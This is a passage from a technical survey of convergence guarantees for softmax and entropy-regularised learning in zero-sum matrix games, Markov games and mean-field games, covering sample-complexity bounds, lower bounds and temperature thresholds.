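times a logarithm. For two actions and ε = 0.1, the temperature is 0.0006, the strategy step is about 10^(−28), and the guarantee requires about 2 × 10^29 plays. Halving ε multiplies this by at least 256.

No one could run the algorithm for that long, but the count is polynomial, unlike the earlier one. Chen and colleagues say that the power of eight is unlikely to be the best possible. They add that Cai, Luo and co-authors reached the same power at about the same time with a different type of rule, and that guarantees for averaged strategies can be better. Later work proves faster rates for the last iterate too, along with lower bounds.

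### What the uniform mixing costs

Mixing in uniform play adds a bias of its own. Suppose play comes to rest where each player's strategy equals its own mixture of softmax and uniform play. The softmax part loses at most τ log A against an exact best response, and the uniform part loses at most 2, because payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Each player's loss is therefore at most τ log A + 2τ, and the Nash gap is at most

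2τ log A + 4τ

With ten actions this is 8.6τ, while the term in the theorem is 180τ. If a sharper proof could replace 18Aτ with this smaller amount and leave the rest of the bound unchanged, the players could use a temperature about 21 times as high. For fixed ε, the count grows with the fifth power of 1/τ, so it would fall by a factor of about four million.

The extra bias affects some games much more than others. Here are the Nash gaps at the resting points of the three small games from before, all at τ = 0.1.

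| Game | Softmax alone | With uniform mixing, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 |
| Strict pure equilibrium | 0.00009 | 0.100 |
| Uneven mixture | 0.049 | 0.054 |

In the game with a strict pure equilibrium, uniform mixing forces each player to use its bad action in 5% of rounds, and that action always lowers its payoff by 1. The bias then falls only in proportion to τ instead of exponentially. The same happens when a player faces a fixed opponent and has one clearly best action.

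In the game with the uneven mixture, the bias was already proportional to τ, so mixing increases it by only about a tenth. The relative increase is larger in games where the softmax was accurate.

### Doing without the mixing

Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, showed that a polynomial sample count is possible with the plain softmax by changing the payoff step and the function that the proof tracks.

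The regularised Nash gap subtracts the entropy of the players' current strategies, and the slope of that entropy is infinite at probability zero. Faizal and colleagues drop the entropy term and add the two players' log-sum-exps, each computed from the true payoffs against the opponent's current strategy. The players' payoffs cancel in a zero-sum game, so this sum is never below the Nash gap and exceeds it by at most 2τ log A. Its curvature is at most A²/τ everywhere, including where an action has probability zero. With two actions and τ = 0.1, this bound is 40, while the corresponding number for the regularised gap is about 49 million.

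The new function doesn't fall to zero at any equilibrium. At the logit equilibrium, it equals τ times the sum of the two players' entropies. The proof can therefore show only that it falls to about 2τ log A, but this is no worse than the bias the players had to accept anyway.

They first apply it to players with full information, who know the payoff table and see each other's mixed strategies. These players take steps of size β towards the exact smoothed best response. After K steps, the Nash gap is at most

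(1 − β)^K V + 2A²β/τ + 2τ log A

where V is the starting value of the function. Here the noise term is gone, and the middle term measures only how far the steps overshoot. Setting τ proportional to ε and β to ε² gives a count of about A³/ε². In a game with two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound is met after about 41,000 steps.

The step size has the same form as the earlier limit of about 2τ² for plain steps in matching pennies. Cen, Wei and Chi's solver avoids that limit with an extra prediction step.

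Comparing this count with 1/ε⁸ shows that, in these proofs, two of the eight powers of 1/ε come from softening and taking small steps, and the other six come from having to estimate payoffs one random play at a time.

### Slow strategies as a source of exploration

For players who see only their own payoffs, Faizal and colleagues use the same strategy step as before but divide the payoff step by the probability of the action played:

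q(a) ← q(a) + (α/π(a)) (R − q(a))

This correction, from Leslie and Collins's individual Q-learning, makes all the estimates move at the same average speed, but the updates for rare actions are now noisy. The variance of an update is proportional to α²/π(a), which would again be exponentially large in 1/τ if an action's probability fell to the softmax floor.

But it takes a long time for a probability to fall that far. In each round the player keeps a fraction 1 − β of its old strategy, and the softmax can only add to that. If the player starts from the uniform strategy, every action still has a probability of at least

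(1 − β)^k/A

after k rounds. The players need about log(1/ε)/β rounds to reduce the effect of the starting point to a fraction ε, and by then (1 − β)^k is about ε. No action has fallen below roughly ε/A at that point, or below some fixed power of ε if the decay is somewhat slower. For ε = 0.1 and two actions, this floor is about 0.05, while the softmax alone would guarantee only about 10^(−24) at the temperature of 0.036 used earlier.

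The players therefore explore enough because they start uniform and change slowly. In the extended version of Chen and colleagues' paper, uniform mixing keeps each action's probability at or above τ/A, which is also proportional to ε. So, as expected, the two counts of plays are almost the same. Faizal and colleagues prove that about A^10/ε^(8+ν) plays are enough, up to a logarithm, for any positive ν, with constants that grow without limit as ν approaches zero. The parameters are also set in nearly the same way, with τ proportional to ε, β/α to τ³, and α to about ε⁵.

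The guarantee for constant steps applies to the strategies at a particular stopping time, which depends on ε. If the players continued with the same steps, the floor (1 − β)^k/A would keep falling, and the argument would eventually no longer apply. Uniform mixing provides a permanent floor, so it is safer for players who don't plan to stop.

The argument about slow strategies doesn't depend on dividing by probabilities, and it also applies to Chen and colleagues' original rule, because the old strategy keeps a weight of (1 − β)^k there too. Their exponential count may therefore be too high for players who start from the uniform strategy and stop in time, although neither paper proves a polynomial bound for that rule without the mixing.

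| Rule | What a player sees | Target | Plays, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, fixed τ (Chen and colleagues) | Own payoffs | Regularised gap of ε | 1/ε, times a constant exponential in 1/τ |
| Softmax (Chen and colleagues) | Own payoffs | Nash gap of ε | Exponential in 1/ε |
| Softmax with uniform mixing (Chen and colleagues) | Own payoffs | Nash gap of ε | A^11/ε⁸ |
| Softmax with weighted payoff steps (Faizal and colleagues) | Own payoffs | Nash gap of ε | A^10/ε^(8+ν) |
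| Softmax (Faizal and colleagues) | Payoff table and opponent's strategy | Nash gap of ε | A³/ε² |

Another way to avoid the exponential is to change the bonus. Faizal and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, who replace the usual entropy with Tsallis entropy, a different measure of randomness. With a suitable version of it, the probability of a bad action falls only as a power of τ, so no extra exploration is necessary. However, the response is no longer a softmax, and Chen and colleagues describe the resulting rate as looser than their own.

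A later version of the paper by Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright, retitled *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games*, extends the approach to more than two players. In a polymatrix game, the players form a network, and each plays a separate matrix game against every neighbour, using the same strategy in all of them. The payoffs of all the players add up to zero, which replaces the cancellation between two opponents that the two-player proof relies on.

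## How fast play can reach equilibrium without a lasting bias, 2021 to 2026

When each player sees only its own payoffs, the softmax rules of Chen and colleagues and of Faizal and colleagues are guaranteed to reach a Nash gap of ε in about 1/ε⁸ plays. Players who only need a good average of their past strategies need about 1/ε² plays. Part of this difference comes from the task rather than from smoothing, because the strategies in use have to be good while the players are still learning. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) quantifies that part.

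### A game in which good play hides the payoffs

The proof uses a game with two actions per player. Player 1 loses either one point or nothing to player 2, and the table gives the chance of losing the point.

| | Player 2 plays first action | Player 2 plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays first action | 2/3 − x | 1/3 + x |
| Player 1 plays second action | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose x is either 0.05 or −0.05, and player 1 doesn't know which. Player 2's equilibrium strategy is an even split in both versions of the game. Player 1's equilibrium strategy is to play the first action 59% of the time if x = 0.05 and 43% of the time if x = −0.05. Whatever mixture player 1 plays, player 2 could gain at least 0.025 by switching strategies in one of the two versions.

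Player 1 therefore has to find out which version it is playing. If player 2 uses its first action with probability 1/2 + δ, player 1 loses the point with probability

1/2 + δ/3 − 2δx after its first action, and 1/2 − δ/3 after its second.

Only the term 2δx depends on the version. At player 2's equilibrium strategy, δ is zero, so both actions lose half the time in both versions and player 1 learns nothing about which version it is in. At δ = 0.01, the first action's chance of losing differs between the versions by 0.002. If player 2 always used its first action, the difference would be 0.1, and player 1 could detect it in about 1/2,500 as many plays.

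The lower bound follows from this. If both players keep the Nash gap near g in every round, player 2 has to keep δ within a few multiples of g, and player 1 has to detect an x of about size g. The payoff difference that player 1 has to detect is then proportional to g². Detecting it in noisy payoffs takes on the order of 1/g⁴ plays, so the gap after T plays cannot shrink faster than T^(−1/4). If only the average strategies have to be good, player 2 can move far from the even split while player 1 learns. The difference is then proportional to g, so detecting it takes on the order of 1/g² plays and the rate is T^(−1/2).

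The exponent depends on how one measures a random gap. Player 2 could play a fixed action in a small fraction g of rounds and the even split in the rest, which raises the expected gap by only about g. The informative rounds each show a difference proportional to g, so player 1 needs 1/g² of them, or 1/g³ rounds in total. The root-mean-square gap gives rare large gaps more weight, so the fraction can be at most g², and player 1 needs 1/g⁴ rounds. The limits are T^(−1/3) for the expected gap and T^(−1/4) for the root-mean-square gap.

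Chen and colleagues bound the expected gap, so their 1/ε⁸ should be compared with 1/ε³. As far as this argument shows, the task accounts for at most three of the eight powers, and the rest come from the rule or its proof. The theorem limits the exponent much more than actual counts. Its constant for the root-mean-square gap is 1/236, so it doesn't restrict players who accept a gap of 0.1.

### Two algorithms that match the limit

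Fiegel and colleagues reach the limit with two algorithms. One works with any learning method whose averages converge. In exploring rounds, both players run one step of the method, and in all other rounds they play the best average found so far. For the expected gap, they explore in round t with probability t^(−1/3), so after a million rounds they have explored about 15,000 times and are exploring in 1% of rounds. Over T rounds, they explore about T^(2/3) times, so the average has a gap of about T^(−1/3), and exploration adds about the same amount.

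Both players have to explore in the same rounds, so they share one random number before play starts. They also have to keep computing averages, which last-iterate methods are supposed to avoid.

The other algorithm uses the entropy bonus. Each player starts with a uniform strategy π and repeats the following steps, with losses scaled between 0 and 1:

1. It replaces each π(a) with π(a)^(1 − ητ) and rescales, which pulls the strategy towards uniform play.
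2. It plays an action a from π, multiplies π(a) by exp(−η × loss/π(a)) and rescales.

With exact payoffs instead of sampled ones, this update would be the basic step of Cen, Wei and Chi's solver. Dividing the sampled loss by π(a), the probability of playing action a, makes it correct on average for every action. The players keep no separate payoff estimates, which could lag behind the opponent's strategy.

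With a step size of η = 2/(τ(t + 1)), the expected relative entropy between the logit equilibrium and the players' strategies before step t is at most 2n/(τ²t), where n is the two players' total number of actions. After T plays, the strategies are therefore at most a distance of order 1/(τ√T) from the logit equilibrium, while the smoothing bias is proportional to τ. Setting the two equal gives a τ and an equilibrium gap of order T^(−1/4).

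For two actions per player, payoffs between −1 and 1 and a gap of 0.1, the theorem gives about 4 × 10^8 plays at a temperature of 0.024. Chen and colleagues' guarantee for the same target was 2 × 10^29 plays. Entropy smoothing is therefore compatible with a number of plays that grows as 1/ε⁴, and most of the plays in the earlier bound came from learning payoff estimates separately from the strategies.

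However, the players must choose T in advance because it determines the temperature. The guarantee is weak in early rounds, and after round T the bias stops them from improving. Fiegel and colleagues address this by repeatedly starting a new copy of the algorithm with a lower temperature and playing it increasingly often as it improves. The players again need a shared random number to decide which copy to play.

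### Playing the average

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct way to turn good averages into good play. Each player runs a learning method privately but plays the running average of the strategies it suggests, so the average is the last iterate.

The learning method uses each action's payoff against the opponent's latest private strategy, which the opponent never plays. The player can calculate this payoff because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy. If an action's payoff is 0.1 against the opponent's first strategy and 0.3 against the average of the first two, its payoff against the second is 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. After t rounds, the player multiplies the payoffs against the average of all t strategies by t and subtracts the sum of the payoffs against the earlier private strategies.

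If players see the exact payoff of every action, this method brings the gap to order (log A)/T at every round, without knowing T and without a lasting bias. The calculation works only if the opponent also plays its running average. Against other opponents, Cai and colleagues suggest switching to a standard method that is safe against any opponent if losses become unexpectedly large.

Players who see only their own sampled payoffs must estimate what each action pays. They play the same average strategy for a whole phase, mixed with a little uniform play. Phase t lasts about A t⁴ plays and uses a uniform weight of 1/t, so each action gets at least about t³ plays and its estimate has an error of about t^(−3/2). Multiplying by t gives t^(−1/2). In the proof, only the squares of these errors add up, and their sum grows like log t, so the gap in phase t is about 1/t, ignoring logarithms. Reaching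 phase t takes about A t⁵/5 plays, so the gap shrinks like T^(−1/5) after T plays, and reaching a gap of ε takes about A/ε⁵ plays.

This improved on a 2023 paper by the same four authors, which proved rates of T^(−1/8) with high probability and T^(−1/6) in expectation. The earlier paper used the same kind of multiplicative steps as the entropy method and kept every action's probability above a floor.

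*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to games in which players choose points from any bounded convex set, such as a set of prices. The feedback is different, because a player sees the exact payoff of the two chosen points. In a matrix game, this would be the average payoff of two mixed strategies, not the result of one random pair of actions.

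That difference affects the rate. In half of the plays of a phase the player uses the average, and in the other half it moves a tiny fraction λ of the way towards a test point. Subtracting the two payoffs and dividing by λ shows how the test point's payoff compares with the average's. The only noise comes from the opponent's moves, which are equally small, so dividing by λ doesn't magnify it. The player can therefore test in half of all plays while losing almost nothing, phases of about t³ plays are enough, and the rate is T^(−1/4) with high probability. With sampled actions, dividing by λ would greatly magnify the noise, so the matching exponent is not evidence that Maiti and colleagues solved the problem in Fiegel and colleagues' setting.

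### Seeing the opponent's actions

The lower bound requires that player 1 never sees player 2's actions. If player 1 saw them, the even split would no longer hide x. In half of the rounds, player 1 would see player 2 choose the first column, where player 1's first action loses with probability 0.617 or 0.717, and could tell which after about 1/x² plays.

Even when players see each other's moves as well as their own payoffs, using that information is difficult. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) give a game with three actions per player in which one pair of actions has a gap of 2ε, but the players can learn this only by sampling two other pairs, each with a gap of about 1. Players who stop sampling those two pairs too early because they look bad never find out how good the first pair is. Mixing the best current estimate with uniform play avoids this mistake but achieves a rate of only t^(−1/4).

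Hait and colleagues instead estimate the payoff table and solve a regularised version of it, updating the strategies only about log t times in t rounds. The gap falls as A²/√t with high probability. A few months later, *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) reduced this to √(A/t), up to logarithms. The players again use averages of private strategies, but they give less weight to a private strategy that relies on actions they rarely play. No method can improve on this rate in general, because finding the best of A actions to within ε already takes about A/ε² plays when the opponent's choice has no effect.

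### Lowering the temperature during play

A fixed temperature leaves a fixed bias, which can be reduced by lowering the temperature as play goes on. Sayin and colleagues' proof allowed only a logarithmic schedule, because the softmax makes bad actions exponentially rare. Even when players see exact payoffs, lowering the temperature continuously gives a weaker guarantee. Cai and colleagues report a rate of T^(−1/4) at every round for such schedules, against log T/T for a fixed temperature chosen for a known number of rounds T. A 2023 paper claimed that restarting with ever lower temperatures gives 1/T at every round, but Cai and colleagues found that its proof covers only some of the rounds.

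Fiegel and colleagues tried a temperature proportional to t^(−1/4) in a 2025 paper but could not prove that it works. As the temperature falls, the logit equilibrium moves towards a Nash equilibrium, but it can move too slowly when a Nash strategy leaves some action unused.

Their next paper, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, solved the problem by replacing the entropy. The bonus is now τ times the sum of log π(a) over all actions, called the log barrier. Setting the derivative to zero as before gives

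π(a) = τ/(μ − q(a))

where μ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A bad action's probability now falls in proportion to τ, not exponentially. With two actions whose payoffs differ by 1 and τ = 0.1, the worse one keeps a probability of 9%, compared with 0.005% under the softmax. The cost is a larger bias. One decision can lose up to (A − 1)τ, or 9τ with ten actions, where the softmax loses at most 2.3τ.

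The log barrier also limits the effect of unlucky samples. A sampled loss is divided by π(a), so it can be huge for a rare action. The barrier's resistance to changing π(a) is proportional to 1/π(a)², so the squared size of the resulting move is always at most about π(a)² × (1/π(a))² = 1. With entropy, the resistance is proportional to only 1/π(a), so the bound is 1/π(a), which is moderate only on average over the actions. The new guarantee holds with high probability because the barrier's bound holds for every sample.

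The rate comes from a short recursion. Fiegel and colleagues set τ proportional to t^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor, and the step size proportional to t^(−3/4). In each round the squared error shrinks by a fraction of about 1/t and gains noise of about t^(−3/2). The squared error settles at about t^(−1/2), so the error is about t^(−1/4), the same size as the bias. They track how far the current strategies are from satisfying the regularised equilibrium conditions rather than their distance from a moving equilibrium, which avoids the difficulty in their earlier attempt. The guarantee holds at all rounds simultaneously, and the players share nothing and don't need to know T.

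### Moving the reference strategy

An entropy bonus is the same as a penalty for departing from uniform play. Another way to remove the bias is to keep τ fixed and change the strategy that the penalty pulls towards. With a reference strategy σ, the smoothed best response becomes

probability of a = σ(a) exp(q(a)/τ) / (sum of σ(b) exp(q(b)/τ) over all actions b)

The players first reach the equilibrium of the game with a uniform reference, which is the ordinary logit equilibrium. They then make their current strategies the new references, reach the new equilibrium, and repeat. If the strategies no longer change when they become the references, then for each player π(a) is proportional to π(a) exp(q(a)/τ). This is only possible if every action in use has the same payoff, as in a Nash equilibrium.

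In the earlier game with odds of one to three, solving the equations at τ = 0.1 gives Nash gaps of 0.049, 0.016, 0.016, 0.008 and 0.002 after each of the first five rounds. Close to the equilibrium, each round divides the distance to it by about 2.7. Reaching a gap of 0.002 with a fixed uniform reference would require a temperature of about 0.004, at which the players respond far more sharply to errors.

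Perolat and co-authors proposed this approach in 2021 for games with hidden information such as poker, and Sokota and co-authors used a version of it in 2022. Cen and colleagues cite Sokota and co-authors for the claim that players with exact payoffs can converge quickly to the regularised equilibrium without a prediction step if they take smaller steps. Later methods by Abe and co-authors add to the payoffs a pull towards a reference strategy, which is updated periodically. Cai and colleagues give the rates of these methods with noisy payoffs as T^(−1/10) for the 2024 version and T^(−1/7) for the 2025 version. Both rates are slower than T^(−1/4), even though the players receive a noisy payoff for every action in every round.

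### Optimistic updates without smoothing

Players can also use prediction instead of a pull. In the optimistic version of multiplicative weights, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of η times its total past payoff, with the latest payoff counted twice. The extra copy serves as a guess about the next round's payoff and counteracts the overshooting that makes players circle an equilibrium. There is no bias, because the total keeps growing and eventually outweighs any fixed amount of smoothing.

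With exact payoffs, the averages of this rule converge at a rate of 1/T, but its last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly, according to a 2024 lower bound that Cai and colleagues recount. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* notes that the bound covers a broad class of rules that never discount old payoffs. Under these rules, once an action has built up a large lead, the lead takes a long time to reverse. The factor 1 − ητ in the entropy-regularised step prevents this by gradually reducing the weight of old payoffs, so a positive temperature helps the last iterate converge but also biases it.

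Optimistic gradient steps, which change the probabilities rather than their logarithms, have a last-iterate guarantee of 1/√T. Accelerated versions reach 1/T, but their bounds depend polynomially on the number of actions. These results all assume exact payoffs. When Cai and colleagues tried to combine an accelerated method with estimated payoffs, the fastest rate they could prove was T^(−1/8), because the proof requires progress in every round and estimation errors accumulate.

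The following guarantees are for matrix games with sampled payoffs. Zhang worked out the dependence on A for the log barrier from Fiegel and colleagues' proof.

| Method | What a player needs besides its own payoffs | Measure of the gap | Plays, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with uniform mixing, Chen and colleagues | Nothing | Expected | A^11/ε⁸ |
| Running average, Cai and colleagues | Nothing | High probability | A/ε⁵ |
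| Explore or exploit, Fiegel and colleagues | A shared random number | Expected | A^(3/2)/ε³ |
| Entropy bonus, Fiegel and colleagues | The number of plays T | Root mean square | A/ε⁴ |
| Log barrier, Fiegel and colleagues | Nothing | High probability | A⁸/ε⁴ |
| Regularised estimated table, Hait and colleagues | The opponent's actions | High probability | A⁴/ε² |
| Weighted averages, Zhang | The opponent's actions | High probability | A/ε² |

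A smaller exponent on 1/ε doesn't always mean fewer plays. With A = 10 actions and equal constants, A/ε⁵ is smaller than A⁸/ε⁴ as long as ε is above 10^(−7).

### The best rates for Markov games

Until 2026, the guarantees for payoff-based learning in zero-sum Markov games were much weaker. Chen and colleagues also combined their softmax rule with minimax value iteration to handle Markov games, and that version needs about 1/ε⁸ plays for its final strategies, ignoring the horizon. Cai and co-authors' 2023 guarantee covers every round but needs slightly more than 1/ε⁹. Zhang's *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (October 2026) reduced the number to 1/ε⁴. A matrix game is a Markov game with one state and γ = 0, so the lower bound of Fiegel and colleagues also applies here, and no guarantee of this kind can have a smaller exponent.

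Zhang's method combines the log barrier with slowly changing values. The players divide play into stretches, each lasting until they have visited every state at least once. Within a stretch, they update their strategies while the values and the temperature stay fixed. A separate, faster average estimates each state's current payoff. At the end of the stretch, the players move each value towards this estimate by a small capped amount and lower the temperature slightly, by less if the values are far from the estimates.

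Separating the two averages is the main improvement, because the estimates can move fast enough to be accurate while the tables that the strategies respond to barely move. The step size is proportional to τ² for the estimates, τ³ for the strategies and τ⁴ for the values. Each stretch lowers the temperature by a fraction proportional to τ⁴, so reaching temperature τ takes about 1/τ⁴ stretches. The gap is proportional to τ, so reaching a gap of ε takes about 1/ε⁴ stretches.

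The full bound on the gap after t plays is of order

(A1 + A2)(L + 1)^(1/4) / ((1 − γ)^(9/4) t^(1/4))

where A1 and A2 are the players' numbers of actions and L is the longest expected time to get from one state to another. Of the exponent 9/4, a power of two comes from turning errors in each state's table into a gap in total payoff. The remaining quarter comes from the values, which take longer to settle when the horizon is long. The number of plays is therefore proportional to (1 − γ)^(−9)/ε⁴. Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies it by a billion if the total gap has to stay the same, and by 100,000 if the gap per step does. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so it doesn't give an actual number of plays for any particular game.

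It also assumes that L is finite for every pair of strategies. The earlier two-room example violates this, because a player who enters a room never leaves. Both players must start from the same value estimates, which keeps those estimates consistent, much as in Baudin and Laraki's rule. Zhang proves that a player using the method approaches a best response if the opponent's strategy converges.

With full information, as in the nested method of Cen, Wei and Chi, the horizon factor falls from the ninth power to the third power, but each iteration uses exact expected payoffs.

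Outside zero-sum games, the horizon can appear in the exponent. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) studies any number of players with arbitrary payoffs who learn without communicating. The target is a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium and is a distribution over joint strategies from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one alternative. The guarantee applies to the whole record of past play, not to the strategies in use at the end.

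For games of H steps, the error after T repetitions is of order T^(−3/(3H+1)) when players see the exact value of each action. Early steps get smaller learning rates than late ones, because a change in early play alters which states the players reach later. Reaching an error of ε takes about (1/ε)^(H + 1/3) repetitions, so each additional step multiplies the number of repetitions by 1/ε. In discounted games, the players can stop at a cutoff length like the one described earlier. Because that length grows with log(1/ε), the number of repetitions grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε.

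Yorulmaz and colleagues also argue that no polynomial-time method can reach high accuracy in general, even with a fixed discount factor. The argument assumes "ETH for PPAD", a conjecture that certain search problems related to finding equilibria take nearly exponential time.

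## Games in which the temperature cannot be lowered, 2021 to 2026

In a zero-sum game, players can choose any temperature τ above zero. A low temperature slows learning and magnifies noise, but softmax players can still converge to the unique logit equilibrium. In general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss, and in games with very many players, learning may converge reliably only if τ is above some threshold. More plays and smaller steps then cannot reduce the bias below a certain level.

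### Two small games with a threshold

Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and both earn 1 if the coins match and −1 if they differ. "Always heads" and "always tails" are both Nash equilibria. Let x be player 1's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let y be the same for player 2. Heads pays player 1 2y more than tails, so at a logit equilibrium

x = tanh(y/τ) and y = tanh(x/τ)

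The function tanh is an S-shaped curve with slope 1 at zero and a smaller slope everywhere else, so if τ is 1 or more, the only solution is x = y = 0, where both players show heads half the time. If τ is below 1, there are three solutions. At τ = 0.5, both players show heads 98%, 50% or 2% of the time. The even split is unstable, because if one player leans slightly towards heads, the other responds by leaning almost 1/τ times as far. Play ends up at 98% or 2%, depending on where it started.

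Low temperatures cause a different problem in Shapley's 1964 game, the three-number game in which fictitious play cycles forever. Its only logit equilibrium, at any temperature, is for both players to choose each number a third of the time. Linearizing the softmax near that point shows that small disturbances grow at the rate 1/(6τ) − 1, so they die out if τ is above 1/6. If τ is below 1/6, play keeps moving because there is no other equilibrium at which to settle.

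### Why zero-sum games have no threshold

Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics*, trace the difference to one sum. They study a continuous-time version of Q-learning in which the logarithm of each action's probability rises at a rate of q(a) − τ log π(a), apart from a shift common to all actions. Cen, Wei and Chi's basic step is the same rule in discrete time, and its resting points are the logit equilibria. The relative entropy between a logit equilibrium and current play changes at the rate

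S − τE

S is the sum, over every action of every player, of the action's difference in probability from equilibrium times its difference in payoff from equilibrium. E is the same sum with the logarithm of the probability in place of the payoff. E is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, because a probability and its logarithm always rise together.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' contributions to S cancel, so play approaches the equilibrium at any τ above zero. The same is true in monotone games, where S is never positive. In the matching game, S = 2xy, which is positive when both players favor the same action. E is at least x² + y², which is at least 2xy, so the entropy outweighs S whenever τ is above 1, the threshold found above.

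Hussain and colleagues also prove a threshold that works for every game with N players:

τ > δ(N − 1)

Here δ is the most that one opponent can change the payoff of any of a player's actions by switching its own action. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It gives a temperature threshold of 2 for the matching game, where the true threshold is 1, and a threshold of 1 for Shapley's game, where the equilibrium is already stable against small disturbances at temperatures above 1/6. At τ = 2, with payoffs between −1 and 1, a softmax player with two actions plays neither action more than 73% of the time, so in the matching game the guarantee holds only where play is far from both pure equilibria.

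Convergence can also reduce what the players earn. In Shapley's game under fictitious play, exactly one player wins in every round of the cycle, so together they earn 1 per round, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium. Hussain and colleagues simulated three-player variants of matching pennies and of Shapley's game, and the total payoff fell as a higher temperature made play converge. It also fell on average across 35 random games.

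### Many players

In zero-sum games, the temperature can still be lowered when there are more players. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) proved in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* that Q-learning converges to the unique logit equilibrium at any positive temperature in networks of two-player games whose payoffs add up to zero, however many players there are.

Outside that class, the general threshold grows with the number of players, but most players in a large system interact with only a few others. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) replaces the number of players with properties of the network, and Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, give a compact version. When every link carries the same two-player game, play converges to a unique logit equilibrium if

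τ > δ_I × ρ(G)

The factor δ_I measures the size of the sum of the two players' payoff tables, which is zero in a zero-sum game. The factor ρ(G) is the spectral radius of the network, which measures how much influence can build up as it passes along the links. With 101 players, it is 2 for a ring, 10 for a star, where everyone is linked only to one central player, and 100 if every player is linked to every other. Leonte and colleagues simulated 200 players with few links each, and learning converged at low temperatures. They contrast this with a 2018 study by Sanders and co-authors, in which every player affected every other and learning failed to converge with as few as five players.

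The comparison between networks depends partly on the assumption that each player earns the sum of its payoffs over all its links. In a ring or a complete network, every player has the same number of links, and that number equals the spectral radius. If players earned the average instead, the threshold would be δ_I in both networks. Adding links in these networks therefore makes convergence harder only because it scales up payoffs relative to the temperature.

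### Responding to a crowd

A mean-field game replaces the opponents with a crowd so large that no single player affects it. Each player's payoffs depend on how the crowd is distributed. At an equilibrium, every player's strategy is optimal given that distribution, and players using the strategy produce the same distribution.

The natural way to find an equilibrium is to start with any crowd, compute the optimal strategy against it, let everyone adopt that strategy, and repeat. With exact best responses, this map can jump when two actions are tied. With the softmax, its sensitivity has a limit. Suppose the crowd's distribution over actions changes by D, adding up the absolute changes, and that this changes no payoff by more than L × D. The softmax then changes each player's strategy, and hence the new crowd, by at most

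L × D/τ

If τ is above L, the map brings any two crowds closer together, so there is only one equilibrium and repeating the map converges to it. If a crowd replaces the opponent in the matching game, L is 1, and the condition again gives the true threshold.

A game can fail this condition and still have only one equilibrium. Suppose people choose between two cafés and prefer the emptier one, which reverses the sign of the payoffs in the matching game. The even split is then the only equilibrium at every temperature. But at τ = 0.5, if everyone responds at once to the previous crowd, the share of people at the first café soon swings between 98% and 2%. Play settles if only a small fraction of people reconsider each time. Unlike the threshold in the matching game, the café threshold therefore comes from the method rather than the game.

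### Crowds that move between states

In a longer game, the crowd is distributed over states, and its present distribution also affects where players go next. Akbaş and colleagues treat the case where players maximise their average payoff per step over an unlimited horizon. Their condition uses three constants:

- L limits how much payoffs depend on the state, the action and the crowd.
- K limits how much the transition probabilities depend on the same three things.
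- ε is the chance, at every step, that the next state is drawn from a fixed distribution regardless of the state, the action and the crowd.

One round of the map multiplies the distance between two crowds by at most

(1 − ε) + K + (K/τ) × (L/ε)(1 + K/ε)

The first term is the part of the old difference that survives one step. The second is the crowd's direct effect on transitions. The last follows the whole loop, in which the crowd changes the action values, the softmax turns that into a change of strategy at a rate proportional to 1/τ, and the new strategy moves the crowd. The map is a contraction if K is below ε and

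τ > K L (ε + K) / (ε² (ε − K))

The table is for games with ten actions and L = 1, so payoffs can differ by at most 2. The last column is τ log 10, an upper bound on how much a player could gain per step by deviating from the softened equilibrium.

| ε | K | Temperature threshold | Bound on the bias there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 6.9 |
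| 0.2 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 17 |

No deviation can gain more than 2 per step, so the last two rows give no useful bound on the quality of the equilibrium. The first row does, but K also limits how much a player's next state depends on its current one, and at K = 0.01 that dependence has almost disappeared. Akbaş and colleagues cite a similar complaint by Yardim and co-authors that earlier guarantees need so much regularisation that the computed equilibrium is heavily biased.

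### Where the horizon goes

Averaging the payoffs removes the effective horizon from the bias bound, because the average entropy bonus per step is at most τ log A however long the game lasts.

The length of the game now affects the threshold instead. The quantity 1/ε is roughly the number of steps for which a player's present state still matters, so it acts as an effective horizon. If K is a fixed fraction of ε, the threshold is proportional to 1/ε. Slowly mixing games therefore require a higher temperature, which increases the bias per step.

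With discounting, both effects occur together. Wang (2026), in *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games Under Model Mismatches*, studies players who are unsure of the transition probabilities and plan for the worst ones in a given set. The softmax version of the method converges if

ρ_mix + L_p + 2L_Q/τ < 1

where ρ_mix is the largest fraction of the difference between two crowds that can survive a step, and L_p and L_Q limit how fast the worst-case transition probabilities and the action values change with the crowd. The factor of 2 comes from a loose estimate of the softmax's sensitivity. The sharper one by Akbaş and colleagues would remove it and halve the threshold.

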